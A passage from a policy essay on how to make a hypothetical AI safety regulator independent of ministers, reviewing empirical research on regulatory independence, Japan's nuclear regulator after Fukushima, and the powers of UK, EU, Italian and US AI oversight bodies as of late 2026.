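An AI override would face this pressure more often, because the Office's important decisions each concern one company with much to gain. Limiting the override to general standards, as section 11 does, would keep ministers out of individual cases. But a minister convinced that a particular delay was a disaster would have no lawful option except to wait. The better compromise is probably to allow an override in a single case but require a vote in parliament before any release.

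### National security

Ministers sometimes know things that the Office does not, because intelligence agencies know who is trying to steal a model even when the Office's testers may understand better what it can do. If an agency learns that foreign spies are inside a developer's network, someone must be able to order the developer to disconnect its servers within hours. Mehta proposes that expert groups agree in advance on responses such as isolating a network, and that the most extreme cases in the United States go to the National Security Council, which advises the president.

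Ministers may also want to move faster than the Office. For example, engineers who defend the power grid could use a delayed model to find the grid's weak points before an attacker does. Only a few named organisations would need access, on secure computers, so this use does not justify putting the model on sale.

Secrecy is harder to handle than speed. A full public explanation of an emergency order might show attackers how to break into the grid. But if a minister can keep the reasons secret just by citing national security, the industry minister will be tempted to find a security reason for releasing the model. The statute could require the government to announce each order at once, including which model it covers and when it expires. A judge and a small cross-party committee could read the secret reasons within a week. The group has to stay small because every extra reader gives spies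 another target. Committee members could not repeat what they had read, but they should be free to say publicly whether they accept that the reasons concerned security. The full reasons should become public after a fixed period, unless the judge agrees to extend it.

### Dividing the decisions for the imagined Office

Parliament could divide the decisions according to whether they depend mainly on values, on evidence or on urgency. The numbers here are only illustrative.

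| Decision | Who makes it | What a minister may do |
|---|---|---|
| The risk limit: for example, the Office must delay any model that lets unskilled people break into a simulated power grid in more than 10 per cent of attempts | Parliament, with a review every two years | Propose an amendment |
| Which tests to run and what the results show | The Office alone | Send evidence, which goes on the public file |
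| Whether a model exceeds the limit, and a delay of up to three months | The Office, subject to court review | End the delay only by published override, after a vote in parliament |
| A delay of more than three months | The cabinet, by published override | Start it at once, but it lapses after 28 days unless parliament approves |
| An emergency order to secure a model or give named defenders access | The minister responsible for security | Act at once for seven days, after which a judge must approve any extension |

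Parliament must vote before a delay can end, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. A longer delay can begin before the vote because parliament can still lift it, although the developer will not recover all its lost sales.

Suppose the Office's testers watched 40 attempts by unskilled people, and 12 succeeded. The success rate is 30 per cent, three times the limit, so the Office orders the delay. The industry minister still thinks the data centre is worth the risk. Under the override, the minister would have to persuade the whole cabinet, including the colleague responsible for electricity. The government would then send parliament its reasons, along with the Office's account of the 12 break-ins, and accept responsibility for what followed. If parliament voted for release, the Office would lift the delay but keep the finding of 12 successes in 40 attempts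 in its report.

If the minister believes instead that grid operators have fixed the weakness, no override is necessary. The testers can repeat the 40 attempts on the repaired system. If only one succeeds, the success rate is 2.5 per cent and the Office can lift the delay itself.

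## Does independence written into law change how regulators behave?

The override, the risk limit and the other rules for the imagined Office will work only if ministers and officials change their behavior because the law requires it. Political scientists have tested whether they do, mostly by studying European agencies that regulate energy, telecoms, finance and competition. Economists have done similar work on central banks. The best estimates suggest that legal independence helps somewhat, and that a country's general respect for law matters more.

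### Scoring independence on paper

Researchers first need a numerical measure of formal independence. The most widely used index comes from *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002), which adapted an earlier index of central bank independence. Gilardi asks 21 questions about an agency's statute and scores each answer between 0 and 1. For example, a term of six to eight years for the agency's head scores 0.80, while a rule that lets whoever appointed the head dismiss them at will scores 0. He averages the answers within each of five groups of questions, then averages the five results, giving each group equal weight.

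Among the 33 regulators he scored, the Belgian and Italian energy regulators ranked highest, at 0.75. The UK's financial regulator at the time scored 0.56. Germany's government regulated electricity itself, and it scored 0.

To score the imagined Office, suppose it has a board appointed on the same terms as its head. The head and board members each serve one seven-year term, the government and parliament choose them together, and nobody may dismiss them over policy. They may hold no other government post, but the statute does not require them to be independent when they are appointed. The Office sends annual reports to the government and parliament for information, and only a court can overturn its decisions. The government funds it, a public auditor checks its budget, and it runs its own staff and organisation. Parliament shares the rule-making by setting the risk limit.

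| Group of questions | Office with all three protections | Office with none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Board | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Relations with government and parliament | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Money and organisation | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Regulatory powers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | **0.68** | **0.63** |

The no-direction rule accounts for the whole difference in score. Gilardi asks whether the law formally states that the agency is independent, and a clause like the GDPR's would probably earn that point, even though he has no question about instructions. If the lack of a rule also let the minister cancel the Office's decisions outright, the score without protections would fall to 0.58. Good-faith immunity and the power to ask a court about jurisdiction don't affect the score, because none of the 21 questions covers them.

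Other changes affect the score in odd ways. Replacing government money with a levy on industry would raise it by 0.05, as much as the no-direction rule. Giving the Office sole charge of AI regulation would add 0.10. A published override would lower it by about 0.03, even if it stopped ministers from interfering in private.

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, criticise the index because its weights are arbitrary, the ranking of some answers is doubtful, and the gaps between answers may not be equal. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each question reveals about an agency's underlying independence, and found that a formal statement of independence reveals far more than the source of the agency's money. They also dropped four questions, including the one about sole charge of a sector. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, they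 object that earlier researchers treated agencies with more power as more independent.

An American measure by the political scientist Jennifer Selin covers more of the indirect pressure a government can apply. According to *Independent Agencies and Research Program Performance*, she scores limits on the appointment of an agency's leaders separately from limits on political review of its decisions. The second score reflects whether the White House can review the agency's budget, lawsuits and draft rules. President Trump's 2025 order on independent agencies would lower that score even for an agency whose leaders kept their posts.

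### Sixteen regulators in law and in practice

In *De facto independence after delegation*, Maggetti (2007) compared the formal independence of 16 European regulators with their independence in practice. He judged actual independence by how often people moved between the agency and politics or industry, how often the agency was in contact with each, and how far outsiders influenced its budget, organisation and regulatory work.

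Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis, a method for small samples. The researcher gives each agency a degree of membership, from 0 to 1, in categories such as "independent in practice", then looks for conditions that go with membership. He concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Some agencies were independent in practice with little formal independence, and others had little freedom despite a strong statute.

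In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) report that Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority seemed more independent from politicians than their statutes suggested, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator seemed less independent. Across the 16 agencies, a difference of 0.3 in formal independence was associated with a difference of only about 0.11 in actual independence, and formal independence accounted for 5 per cent of the variation.

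This is weak evidence that the law makes no difference. Gilardi and Maggetti estimated the slope at 0.37, with a standard error of 0.43, so the true slope could plausibly be zero, or it could be above one, in which case the law would matter a great deal. Sixteen agencies are too few to tell. But a single clear exception among them is enough to refute the simple idea that a good statute guarantees independence.

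### Who loses the job after an election

Hanretty and Koop wanted a larger sample, so they chose a cruder measure of actual independence. They recorded when 321 chief executives of 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries took and left their posts. They calculated how often a new chief executive arrived within six months of a change of government, and how quickly chief executives turned over overall. They treated an agency as more independent if both figures were low.

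Jorge Vasconcelos, the head of Portugal's energy regulator, left in the kind of dispute that turnover figures are meant to detect. In December 2006 the government limited a rise in electricity network charges to 6 per cent, although the regulator had proposed allowing up to 16 per cent. Vasconcelos resigned in protest. The government dismissed him at once, which prevented him from appearing before a parliamentary committee as head of the regulator. Two weeks later it appointed someone who had been a junior minister in earlier socialist governments. Vasconcelos's departure would raise the turnover figure, but it would not count as a replacement after a change of government, because the same government had been in power since 2005.

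Hanretty and Koop found that agencies with more formal independence also had more actual independence. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence was associated with a rise of about 0.2 on their scale of actual independence, where agencies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.82. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the UK, was associated with a rise more than twice as large.

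They use Greece's financial markets regulator to show the limits of legal reform. To make it as independent as Germany's, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator nearly the strongest statute in the sample. The statute alone would achieve less than half of the improvement. Still, a parliament can pass a statute in a few months, and nobody knows how to raise respect for law that quickly.

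The finding is somewhat fragile. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, and the link appeared only once Hanretty and Koop allowed for differences between countries. When they counted replacements within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the evidence weakened and fell just short of the loosest usual standard of statistical significance.

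Long tenure can also be a sign of obedience, since a government has no reason to replace a head who does as it wishes. Hanretty and Koop checked for this among the 26 heads who had served at least 12 years. Eighteen had worked at agencies where a change of government had never led to a new head, and they found no sign of subservience in the biographies of the other eight. This is reassuring about those 26, but heads with shorter terms may still have kept their posts by avoiding trouble.

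### Whom governments appoint

If a government cannot instruct an agency or easily dismiss its head, it has more reason to choose a head who already agrees with it. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) tested this with about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. Ennser-Jedenastik searched biographies for links to a party, such as a seat in parliament, a candidacy, party membership or a job as a politician's aide.

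Among the fifth of appointments made at the least independent agencies, 14 per cent went to people with links to a governing party, compared with 35 per cent among the fifth made at the most independent agencies. The pattern remained after controlling for the country, the rule of law, the size and age of the agency, and the seniority of the post. In the study's models, the chance that a government would appoint someone linked to it rose from 3 per cent at an agency with no formal independence to between 26 and 28 per cent at the most independent agencies in the sample.

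Causation could run the other way, because a country known for giving public jobs to party members may have the greatest need for an independent agency to convince investors that its regulation is fair. Ennser-Jedenastik reduced this problem by comparing agencies within the same country, and still found the pattern. But he measured whom governments appointed, not what those people decided, and a party link does not prove that someone will do what the party wants.

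*Credibility vs. Control*, a companion study of about 300 agency heads by Ennser-Jedenastik, found that formal independence also protects heads linked to opposition parties from removal. At agencies with average independence, these heads had 3.8 times the removal risk of heads with no party link one year after appointment, and 1.7 times the risk after three years. The difference shrank or disappeared at more independent agencies. The estimate depends on few people, though, because after two years only 25 heads with opposition links were still at agencies where independence was low enough for the higher risk to apply.

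The companion study found no clear link between formal independence and the appointment of government supporters. Government supporters made up 20 per cent of heads at the least independent agencies, 29 per cent in the middle group and 23 per cent at the most independent. The companion study covered only heads, while the larger study also covered deputies and board members. Its comparison also did not adjust for differences between countries. The rise in party appointments is therefore less certain than the larger study alone suggests.

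The two findings are compatible. When posts are secure, a government has more difficulty removing its predecessor's appointee, but its own appointments are more valuable because the next government will have the same difficulty. A minister who expects the head of the Office to serve seven years will choose more carefully. A statute that protects the head from dismissal but leaves the appointment to one minister may therefore give that minister's party influence long after it loses an election. Requiring support from both sides of parliament would reduce that risk, but it would also lead to more vacancies and perhaps blander candidates.

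### Better decisions and lower inflation

Independence from politicians is useful only if it leads an agency to make better decisions. Koop and Hanretty tested whether it does in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016), which covers competition authorities in 30 developed countries. They report that authorities with more formal independence did better work, but that formal accountability to politicians did not improve quality.

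Evidence that formal independence improves economic outcomes is harder to find. Across the EU, the formal independence of a country's competition agency had no significant effect on consumer prices or foreign investment. That may be because many other things affect both, so even an excellent agency's effect could be hard to detect. Guidi (2015), in *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement*, argues that governments should not take the benefits for granted and should weigh them against the drawbacks of delegation.

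Central banks offer a clearer test because economists can measure inflation. In a classic 1992 study, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries over four decades and calculated how often each bank's governor changed. In industrial countries, stronger legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries it did not, but inflation was higher where governors changed often. Governments there may have ignored the law and replaced governors who resisted them, or governors may have lost their jobs because inflation was high.

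According to Ennser-Jedenastik, later researchers tend to find lower inflation where central banks are more independent, but the size of the effect depends on the countries and years they choose, and it seems stronger in rich countries. In one of the more favourable re-tests, Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez studied 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013. They reported in 2020 that legal independence went with lower inflation, particularly in more democratic countries. They had far more reforms to study than Cukierman and his colleagues did, because many countries strengthened their central bank laws in the 1990s.

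In 2024 the economist Thomas Drechsel measured political pressure directly, using archives to count American presidents' meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. A call is not necessarily pressure, so he relied on the well-documented case of President Nixon, who pushed the bank's chair, Arthur Burns, for lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Drechsel estimated that such pressure raised prices for years without lasting gains in output. The bank's governors had the same legal protection against dismissal under Nixon as under presidents who left the bank alone.

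### Why the studies disagree

The researchers used "independence" to mean different things. Maggetti measured contacts and influence, Hanretty and Koop measured how long agency heads kept their posts, and Ennser-Jedenastik measured party links. An agency could therefore do well on one measure and badly on another. If a government appointed a party loyalist who then served for 12 years under three governments, Hanretty and Koop would count the long tenure as a sign of independence, while Ennser-Jedenastik would count the appointment as political.

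Political systems also complicate the comparison. Governments that need the agreement of many parties or institutions find it hard to punish a regulator, and Hanretty and Koop found that agencies in such countries have more actual independence. But Gilardi found that these countries tend to give agencies less formal independence, perhaps because their policies are already stable. Agencies with weaker legal protection therefore tend to be in countries where governments find it hard to punish them, so a simple comparison can hide a real effect of the law. This may partly explain why Hanretty and Koop found almost no correlation between formal and actual independence until they accounted for the political system.

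It is also possible to overestimate the law's effect. Countries whose politicians already respect independent bodies may be readier to write independence into law, which would then seem to cause good behaviour that would have happened anyway. Controlling for the rule of law reduces this problem, but the available scores describe whole countries, so they cannot show whether a particular minister would have left a particular regulator alone.

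### Japan's nuclear regulators

Following one country through a reform avoids some of these difficulties. Before 2011, Japan's main nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

The Japanese parliament set up its own inquiry, chaired by the doctor Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 it called the accident a "manmade" disaster and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, but the agency had not made TEPCO act.

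The agency's place inside the ministry was only part of the problem. Moving a regulator out of an industry ministry does not help much if the regulator still lets the industry write the justification for its decisions. The inquiry also criticised Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which was separate from the ministry. In the early 1990s the commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, decided that they need not, and asked the power companies to draft the justification.

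In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its chair and four other commissioners to five-year terms with parliament's consent, and the law requires them to act independently. The authority is attached to the environment ministry. Parliament also restricted its staff from moving back to the ministries that promote nuclear power, although many of the staff had come from the old agency.

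The new authority has been stricter in ways that cost companies money. It issued new safety standards in 2013 and applied them to existing reactors, and by the end of 2024 only 14 reactors had restarted. From 2021 to December 2023 it barred TEPCO from running its largest plant because of security failures. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time under the new standards, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor at Tsuruga.

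Governments still found ways to influence the authority. In 2014 Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whose strict approach to earthquake risk had annoyed power companies, left when his term ended. The same year the government appointed a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry. In February 2023 the authority voted four to one for new rules that would let some reactors operate for more than 60 years. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said that neither new science nor safety required the change. Other commissioners complained of being rushed, because the government wanted to submit a bill to parliament. The authority's staff had held talks with the industry ministry before the commissioners formally took up the matter.

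The stricter decisions cannot all be due to the authority's independence, because Fukushima also changed public opinion, the safety standards and the political damage another accident would do. In the studies of supervisors' liability, too, several things changed at once. A regulator inside the old ministry might also have become stricter in 2012, but it would probably have found it harder to keep reactors closed for a decade while its minister wanted them open.

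### What would count as better evidence

Researchers could learn more from reforms that governments did not choose. Germany freed the data protection authorities that supervise private companies from state scrutiny only after losing in court, so an existing respect for independence does not explain the reform. A researcher could compare how these authorities' decisions changed after the reform with how decisions about public bodies changed over the same period, since the supervisors of public bodies were already independent. Some German states gave both jobs to a single authority at about the same time, which would complicate the comparison.

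The comparison group matters because regulators' behaviour can change for reasons other than the rule. In a made-up example, regulators in one group of countries weaken 30 per cent of their pending orders after a minister contacts them. Their parliaments then adopt a no-direction rule, and the figure falls to 15 per cent. In similar countries without the rule, it falls from 30 to 25 per cent over the same years, perhaps because journalists are paying more attention. The best estimate of the rule's effect is therefore a fall of 10 percentage points, not 15.

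Such a study is possible only if regulators record their contacts with ministers and the reasons for their decisions. An AI statute could require a public log of contacts, which would also give researchers data. They would need to check the log against diaries and emails, because a stricter rule might only lead ministers to make calls that nobody records.

Researchers could also use *Trump v. Slaughter* to compare decisions at agencies whose leaders lost their protection against dismissal with decisions at agencies whose leaders never had it. The ruling's effect will be hard to isolate, because President Trump had begun dismissing protected commissioners more than a year earlier, and other commissioners may already have changed how they voted.

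### From central banks and utilities to AI

The evidence on dismissal and appointment probably applies best to AI regulators, because those incentives do not depend on what a regulator oversees. The rule of law should matter for AI regulators too, since a strict ban on outside direction will not achieve much by itself in a country whose ministers ignore court rulings.

Governments may have less reason to respect an AI regulator's legal independence. Those that opened their energy and telecoms markets needed private investors, who would stay away if they expected ministers to favour the old state monopoly, so leaving the regulator alone brought in money. The imagined minister has the opposite incentive, because the developer may take its data centre elsewhere if the Office is too strict. Gilardi found that economic regulators had more formal independence than food safety and medicines regulators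 did. An AI safety regulator is more like the second group, so ministers may be less willing to grant it independence and quicker to regret doing so. Hospitals and power companies might want tests they can trust before they buy AI systems, but they would have to lobby for the Office as hard as developers lobby against it.

Most of this research also concerns only independence from politicians. Hanretty and Koop deliberately left out influence by regulated companies. They cite Maggetti's suggestion that an agency that depends on its industry may be better able to resist ministers, because it cannot serve both. If so, an AI regulator that relies on developers for models and expertise could score well on independence from government because the developers have captured it.

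A new AI regulator would also start without a reputation. Gilardi and Maggetti report that older agencies tend to have more actual independence from politicians, although Hanretty and Koop found no significant effect of age. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) stresses that legal safeguards work only if they shape the daily work of leaders and staff, and that how a regulator recruits and keeps staff helps determine whether it can act independently. The Office could build habits of independence on easy cases, for example by refusing to discuss a pending model, even a minor one, with a minister who asks only how the test is going.

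The existing estimates are probably least informative about the three protections themselves. The no-direction rule changed the Office's score by 0.05. If a difference of that size had the average effect that Hanretty and Koop found, it would move actual independence by about a sixteenth of the typical difference between agencies. This calculation is rough because they used their own version of the score. It is also a poor guide to the rule's value, because they measured actual independence by how long agency heads kept their posts, while a no-direction rule is meant to affect individual decisions. None of these studies tested immunity or the power to ask a court about jurisdiction.

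A regulator's average behavior matters less in AI than in fields such as telecoms. A telecoms regulator that yields to pressure on one price in twenty has still set nineteen properly, and it can correct the other the next year. If the Office assesses twenty models a year and yields on one, that model is likely to be the one with the most money behind it, and may also be the most capable. If its developer publishes the weights, the Office cannot correct the decision the next year.

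## Which of these protections do today's AI oversight bodies have?

The imagined Office has a rule against outside direction, good-faith immunity for its staff, and a way to ask a court what it may oversee. None of the six public bodies in this table has all three. "None found" means that a body's governing texts appear to have no provision on that point.

| Body | Who may instruct it | Who can dismiss its head | Staff immunity | Who settles its jurisdiction | Who pays |
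|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | Its department | None found | Developers, by agreeing to a test | UK government |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The European Commission | Yes, for official acts, unless the Commission waives it | The Commission, then the EU's courts | EU budget |
| Italy's cybersecurity agency | The Prime Minister | The Prime Minister | None found | The courts | Italian government |
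| US federal testing centre | The President and the Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | Yes, under a law for all federal employees | Developers, by agreeing to a test | US government |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The Governor | The Governor | Partly, under general state law | State courts | California |
| California's Attorney General | In practice, nobody | Voters, or the legislature by impeachment | Partly, under general state law | State courts | California |

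### A British institute without a statute

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and no law stops a minister from telling its testers what to study. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute, and the government announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change of remit may have been sensible, but it did not need parliament's approval. The government has since abolished the science department that housed the Institute, as Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* mentions in passing. A statute would have kept the Institute's duties and its head's terms of office in force through the reorganisation.

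On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs parts of a letter from the Institute. Lynch and Corbett's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes its warning that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the Institute was highly uncertain about this. The staff evidently felt able to send the government bad news, but the Institute has little control over what the public hears. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* records that the Institute published the letter because the Prime Minister asked it to. A New Zealand ombudsman, by contrast, can report to the House without a prime minister's request if a department ignores the ombudsman's recommendations.

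The Institute also issues joint statements with the government. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release about a package of government measures, names the Institute among the organisations that issued it. This is not improper for part of a government, but it would look odd from a regulator that might soon have to criticise those measures.

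Funding is the Institute's strongest point. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Some came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of them for less pay. Because all its funding comes from the state, no developer can threaten its budget, but the minister can. Staff are also under strict non-disclosure agreements, so a tester who thought ministers had softened a finding could not easily say so in public.

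If a developer sued one of those testers personally, the tester could not rely on a clause like New Zealand's section 26. The government usually protects civil servants who act honestly, but this is only a practice, and the people who decide whether to follow it work for ministers.

In its reply to an earlier parliamentary inquiry, the government promised to put the Institute "on a statutory footing" to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Because that work was voluntary, even the promised statute might have left the Institute unable to demand a model from a developer. By July 2025 the government's emphasis had changed. Asked whether the Institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate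 most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). She added that departments were giving those regulators "clear strategic direction".

Her answer is reasonable for a hospital's diagnostic software, which a health regulator understands better than an AI regulator would. It fits frontier models badly, because a hospital, a bank and a power company may all use the same model at the same time, and none of their regulators can test it before release. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counted at least 13 UK regulators with some responsibility for AI in February 2026, none of them dedicated to it.

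### Two committees ask for a regulator

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of the UK parliament, called for a single independent statutory body. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the body would oversee AI companies, write codes of practice and impose sanctions. The law would impose heavier duties on higher-risk systems and ban some uses. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* says the committee insisted that neither the bill nor the regulator should compromise AI's economic potential.

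On 13 October, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, and put their evidence to four developers the same day. The AI Security Institute then appeared on a panel with senior government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its findings five weeks later.

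The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the Institute's work invaluable but states that the Institute "is not a regulator". The committee found that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The imagined Office faces the same kind of disagreement, but it can order a delay, while the Institute can only argue for one.

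The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access, require incident reports or halt a release. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the Institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, this regulator could pause risky training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service already in use. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. This would settle much of the imagined developer's argument that its model is only an update, because reassessment would depend on what the update can do.

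The two committees seem to disagree about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Alex Sobel, chair of the human rights committee, wants a regulator "to set policy, monitor performance" and enforce, as quoted in LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. The business committee would give that decision to ministers, who answer to parliament and would use technical evidence from the Institute. The regulator would enforce the limits ministers chose.

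The business committee answers the democratic objection better, since voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk. But under its division of labour, a minister could clear a pending model by raising the limit just above the model's score, unless the bill required parliament to vote on the change or applied new limits only to models submitted later.

The committee asked what the law lets a regulator do to companies. None of the ten gaps it listed concerns the regulator's own position, such as how its head is appointed or how its staff are protected.

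### Powers for ministers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government meanwhile sought some powers for itself, tabling a new clause on 19 October 2026 for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services such as energy and transport. The clause's official purpose, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would supply the details.

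Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as much broader than that. If an energy company relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and fall under the bill, wherever it was based. The government would have wide discretion to inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to run tests, and politicians could punish a refusal. She also complains that the government introduced these powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps one day for debate.

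Smith also objects that regulation delays Britain's access to models it cannot build. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The UK had no statute on frontier AI, so its 7 per cent must have other causes, such as data protection law or business decisions. The gap of four percentage points between the UK and the EU is a better estimate of the AI Act's effect, though still a rough one.

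The clause would supply some compulsory testing, which is the remedy the Institute most obviously lacks. But the power to inspect a developer would belong to a minister, who could choose not to use it, and this matters most for independence. In the imagined case, a government that wanted the data centre could leave the developer off its list of critical suppliers, and the matter would never reach a court. Leaving the detail to secondary legislation adds to ministers' control, because parliament can normally accept or reject such rules but not amend them.

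Backbenchers and peers proposed alternatives. Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments about statutory powers for the Institute. Lord Birt proposed replacing the existing cyber regulators with a single Office for Cyber Resilience. According to Mondaq, the government was rejecting the single-regulator model in the autumn.

Two further amendments concerned emergencies. In May 2026 Sobel proposed letting a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened a catastrophe. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the minister would have had to give operators as much notice as possible, so that they could challenge the order in the High Court. Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a similar power in the Lords, but the government resisted it, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (quoted in Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience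 Bill*). Sobel's two positions can be reconciled, since a minister can hold emergency powers without deciding routine releases.

Burnham's statement of 30 November came twelve days after the business committee's report. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. For now, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with evaluation. A committee of ministers can find money and settle disputes between departments, but it also gives more ministers a reason to take an interest in a pending test.

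### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office can do what the British committees want a regulator to do. It can demand information and access to a general-purpose model. The Commission can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market, or fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the European Commission rather than a separate legal body, and the Office forms part of the Commission's department for digital policy. EU treaty law forbids the commissioners to seek or take instructions from any government, so a national minister could not lawfully order them to be lenient with a local developer. But within the Commission, the commissioner for technology may direct the Office's officials and is also responsible for building up Europe's AI industry.

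Austria had a similar arrangement for its data protection commission, whose staff belonged to the Chancellor's department. The EU Court of Justice ruled against it in 2012 under a law that required "complete independence". The AI Act has no such requirement for the AI Office, so the ruling does not bind the European Commission here. However, the court's reasoning about officials who expect a superior's appraisal also applies to the AI Office's staff.

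Article 68 of the AI Act contains a no-direction rule for the panel of independent scientists who advise the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. They may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" in their work for the panel. The officials who act on their advice have no such protection. The panel's independence still helps somewhat, because an official who ignored a clear alert would have to explain why, at least to the panel.

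The AI Office's staff have stronger immunity than any of the ombudsmen or supervisors described earlier. A protocol to the EU treaties protects all EU officials from legal proceedings over what they do, say or write in their official capacity, even after they leave and whether or not they acted in good faith. However, the Commission, which employs the AI Office's staff, must waive their immunity when it considers that doing so would not harm the EU's interests. A developer harmed by an unlawful decision could still claim damages from the EU itself, but would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it.

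If the Office doubts its own jurisdiction over a model, it has no procedure for asking a court beforehand.

### What Article 70 requires of national authorities

The AI Act leaves oversight of most AI products, such as software for screening job applicants, to national authorities. Article 70 requires these authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". They must have enough money and permanent staff who understand AI, and member states must report on these resources to the Commission every two years.

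The GDPR demands much more than Article 70 of the AI Act. Article 70 does not use the word "complete", on which the EU's judges relied heavily in 2010, and it does not ban outside instructions, set a minimum term for the head of an authority or specify grounds for dismissal. A government could argue that an ordinary agency satisfies the article as long as ministers stay out of individual cases. A court might agree, or it might reason as the EU's judges did in 2010 and infer a ban on instructions from the word "independently". Governments can choose either reading until somebody brings a case.

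The AI Act is stricter about who supervises AI used by police, border guards and courts, because the government itself is the user. The supervisor must be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence.

The bill that Germany's federal cabinet approved in February 2026 makes the Federal Network Agency the main AI supervisor and creates an independent chamber inside it for those sensitive uses. Germany lost its energy case in 2021 because this same agency depended on government regulations. Germany's data protection authorities argued that the work should go to them because they already had the required independence. The government's plan keeps AI expertise in one place, but it gives a single agency two standards of independence. A company selling a hiring tool would deal with the part that only has to meet Article 70. The chamber would depend on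 the rest of the agency for much of its daily support unless the law gave it its own staff.

The Irish government published an outline of its bill the same month. The bill would create an AI Office of Ireland, an independent statutory body attached to the enterprise department, to coordinate more than a dozen existing authorities. Part of that department's job is to attract American technology companies, many of which have their European headquarters in Ireland. The office's independence will depend largely on whether the final act only declares it independent or also sets rules for how a minister may appoint, fund and remove the people who run it.

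Italy's AI law of September 2025 gave oversight to two government agencies. The Agency for Digital Italy authorises the organisations that certify AI systems, while the National Cybersecurity Agency inspects products and can impose penalties. The Prime Minister has general direction of cybersecurity policy, and appoints and removes the cybersecurity agency's director. If the Prime Minister could remove the director over an unwelcome inspection, the requirement in Article 70 to act "independently" gives little protection. The Italian government could argue that a prime minister must be able to take responsibility for an agency that also deals with hostile states. That is a good reason for political control of the agency, but it doesn't justify making the agency an AI inspector.

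None of these national authorities supervises the developers of frontier models. For those, everything depends on the AI Office.

### Washington

The British institute's American counterpart, a centre in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission that included defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, carried by WSOC-TV. It received about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British institute spends.

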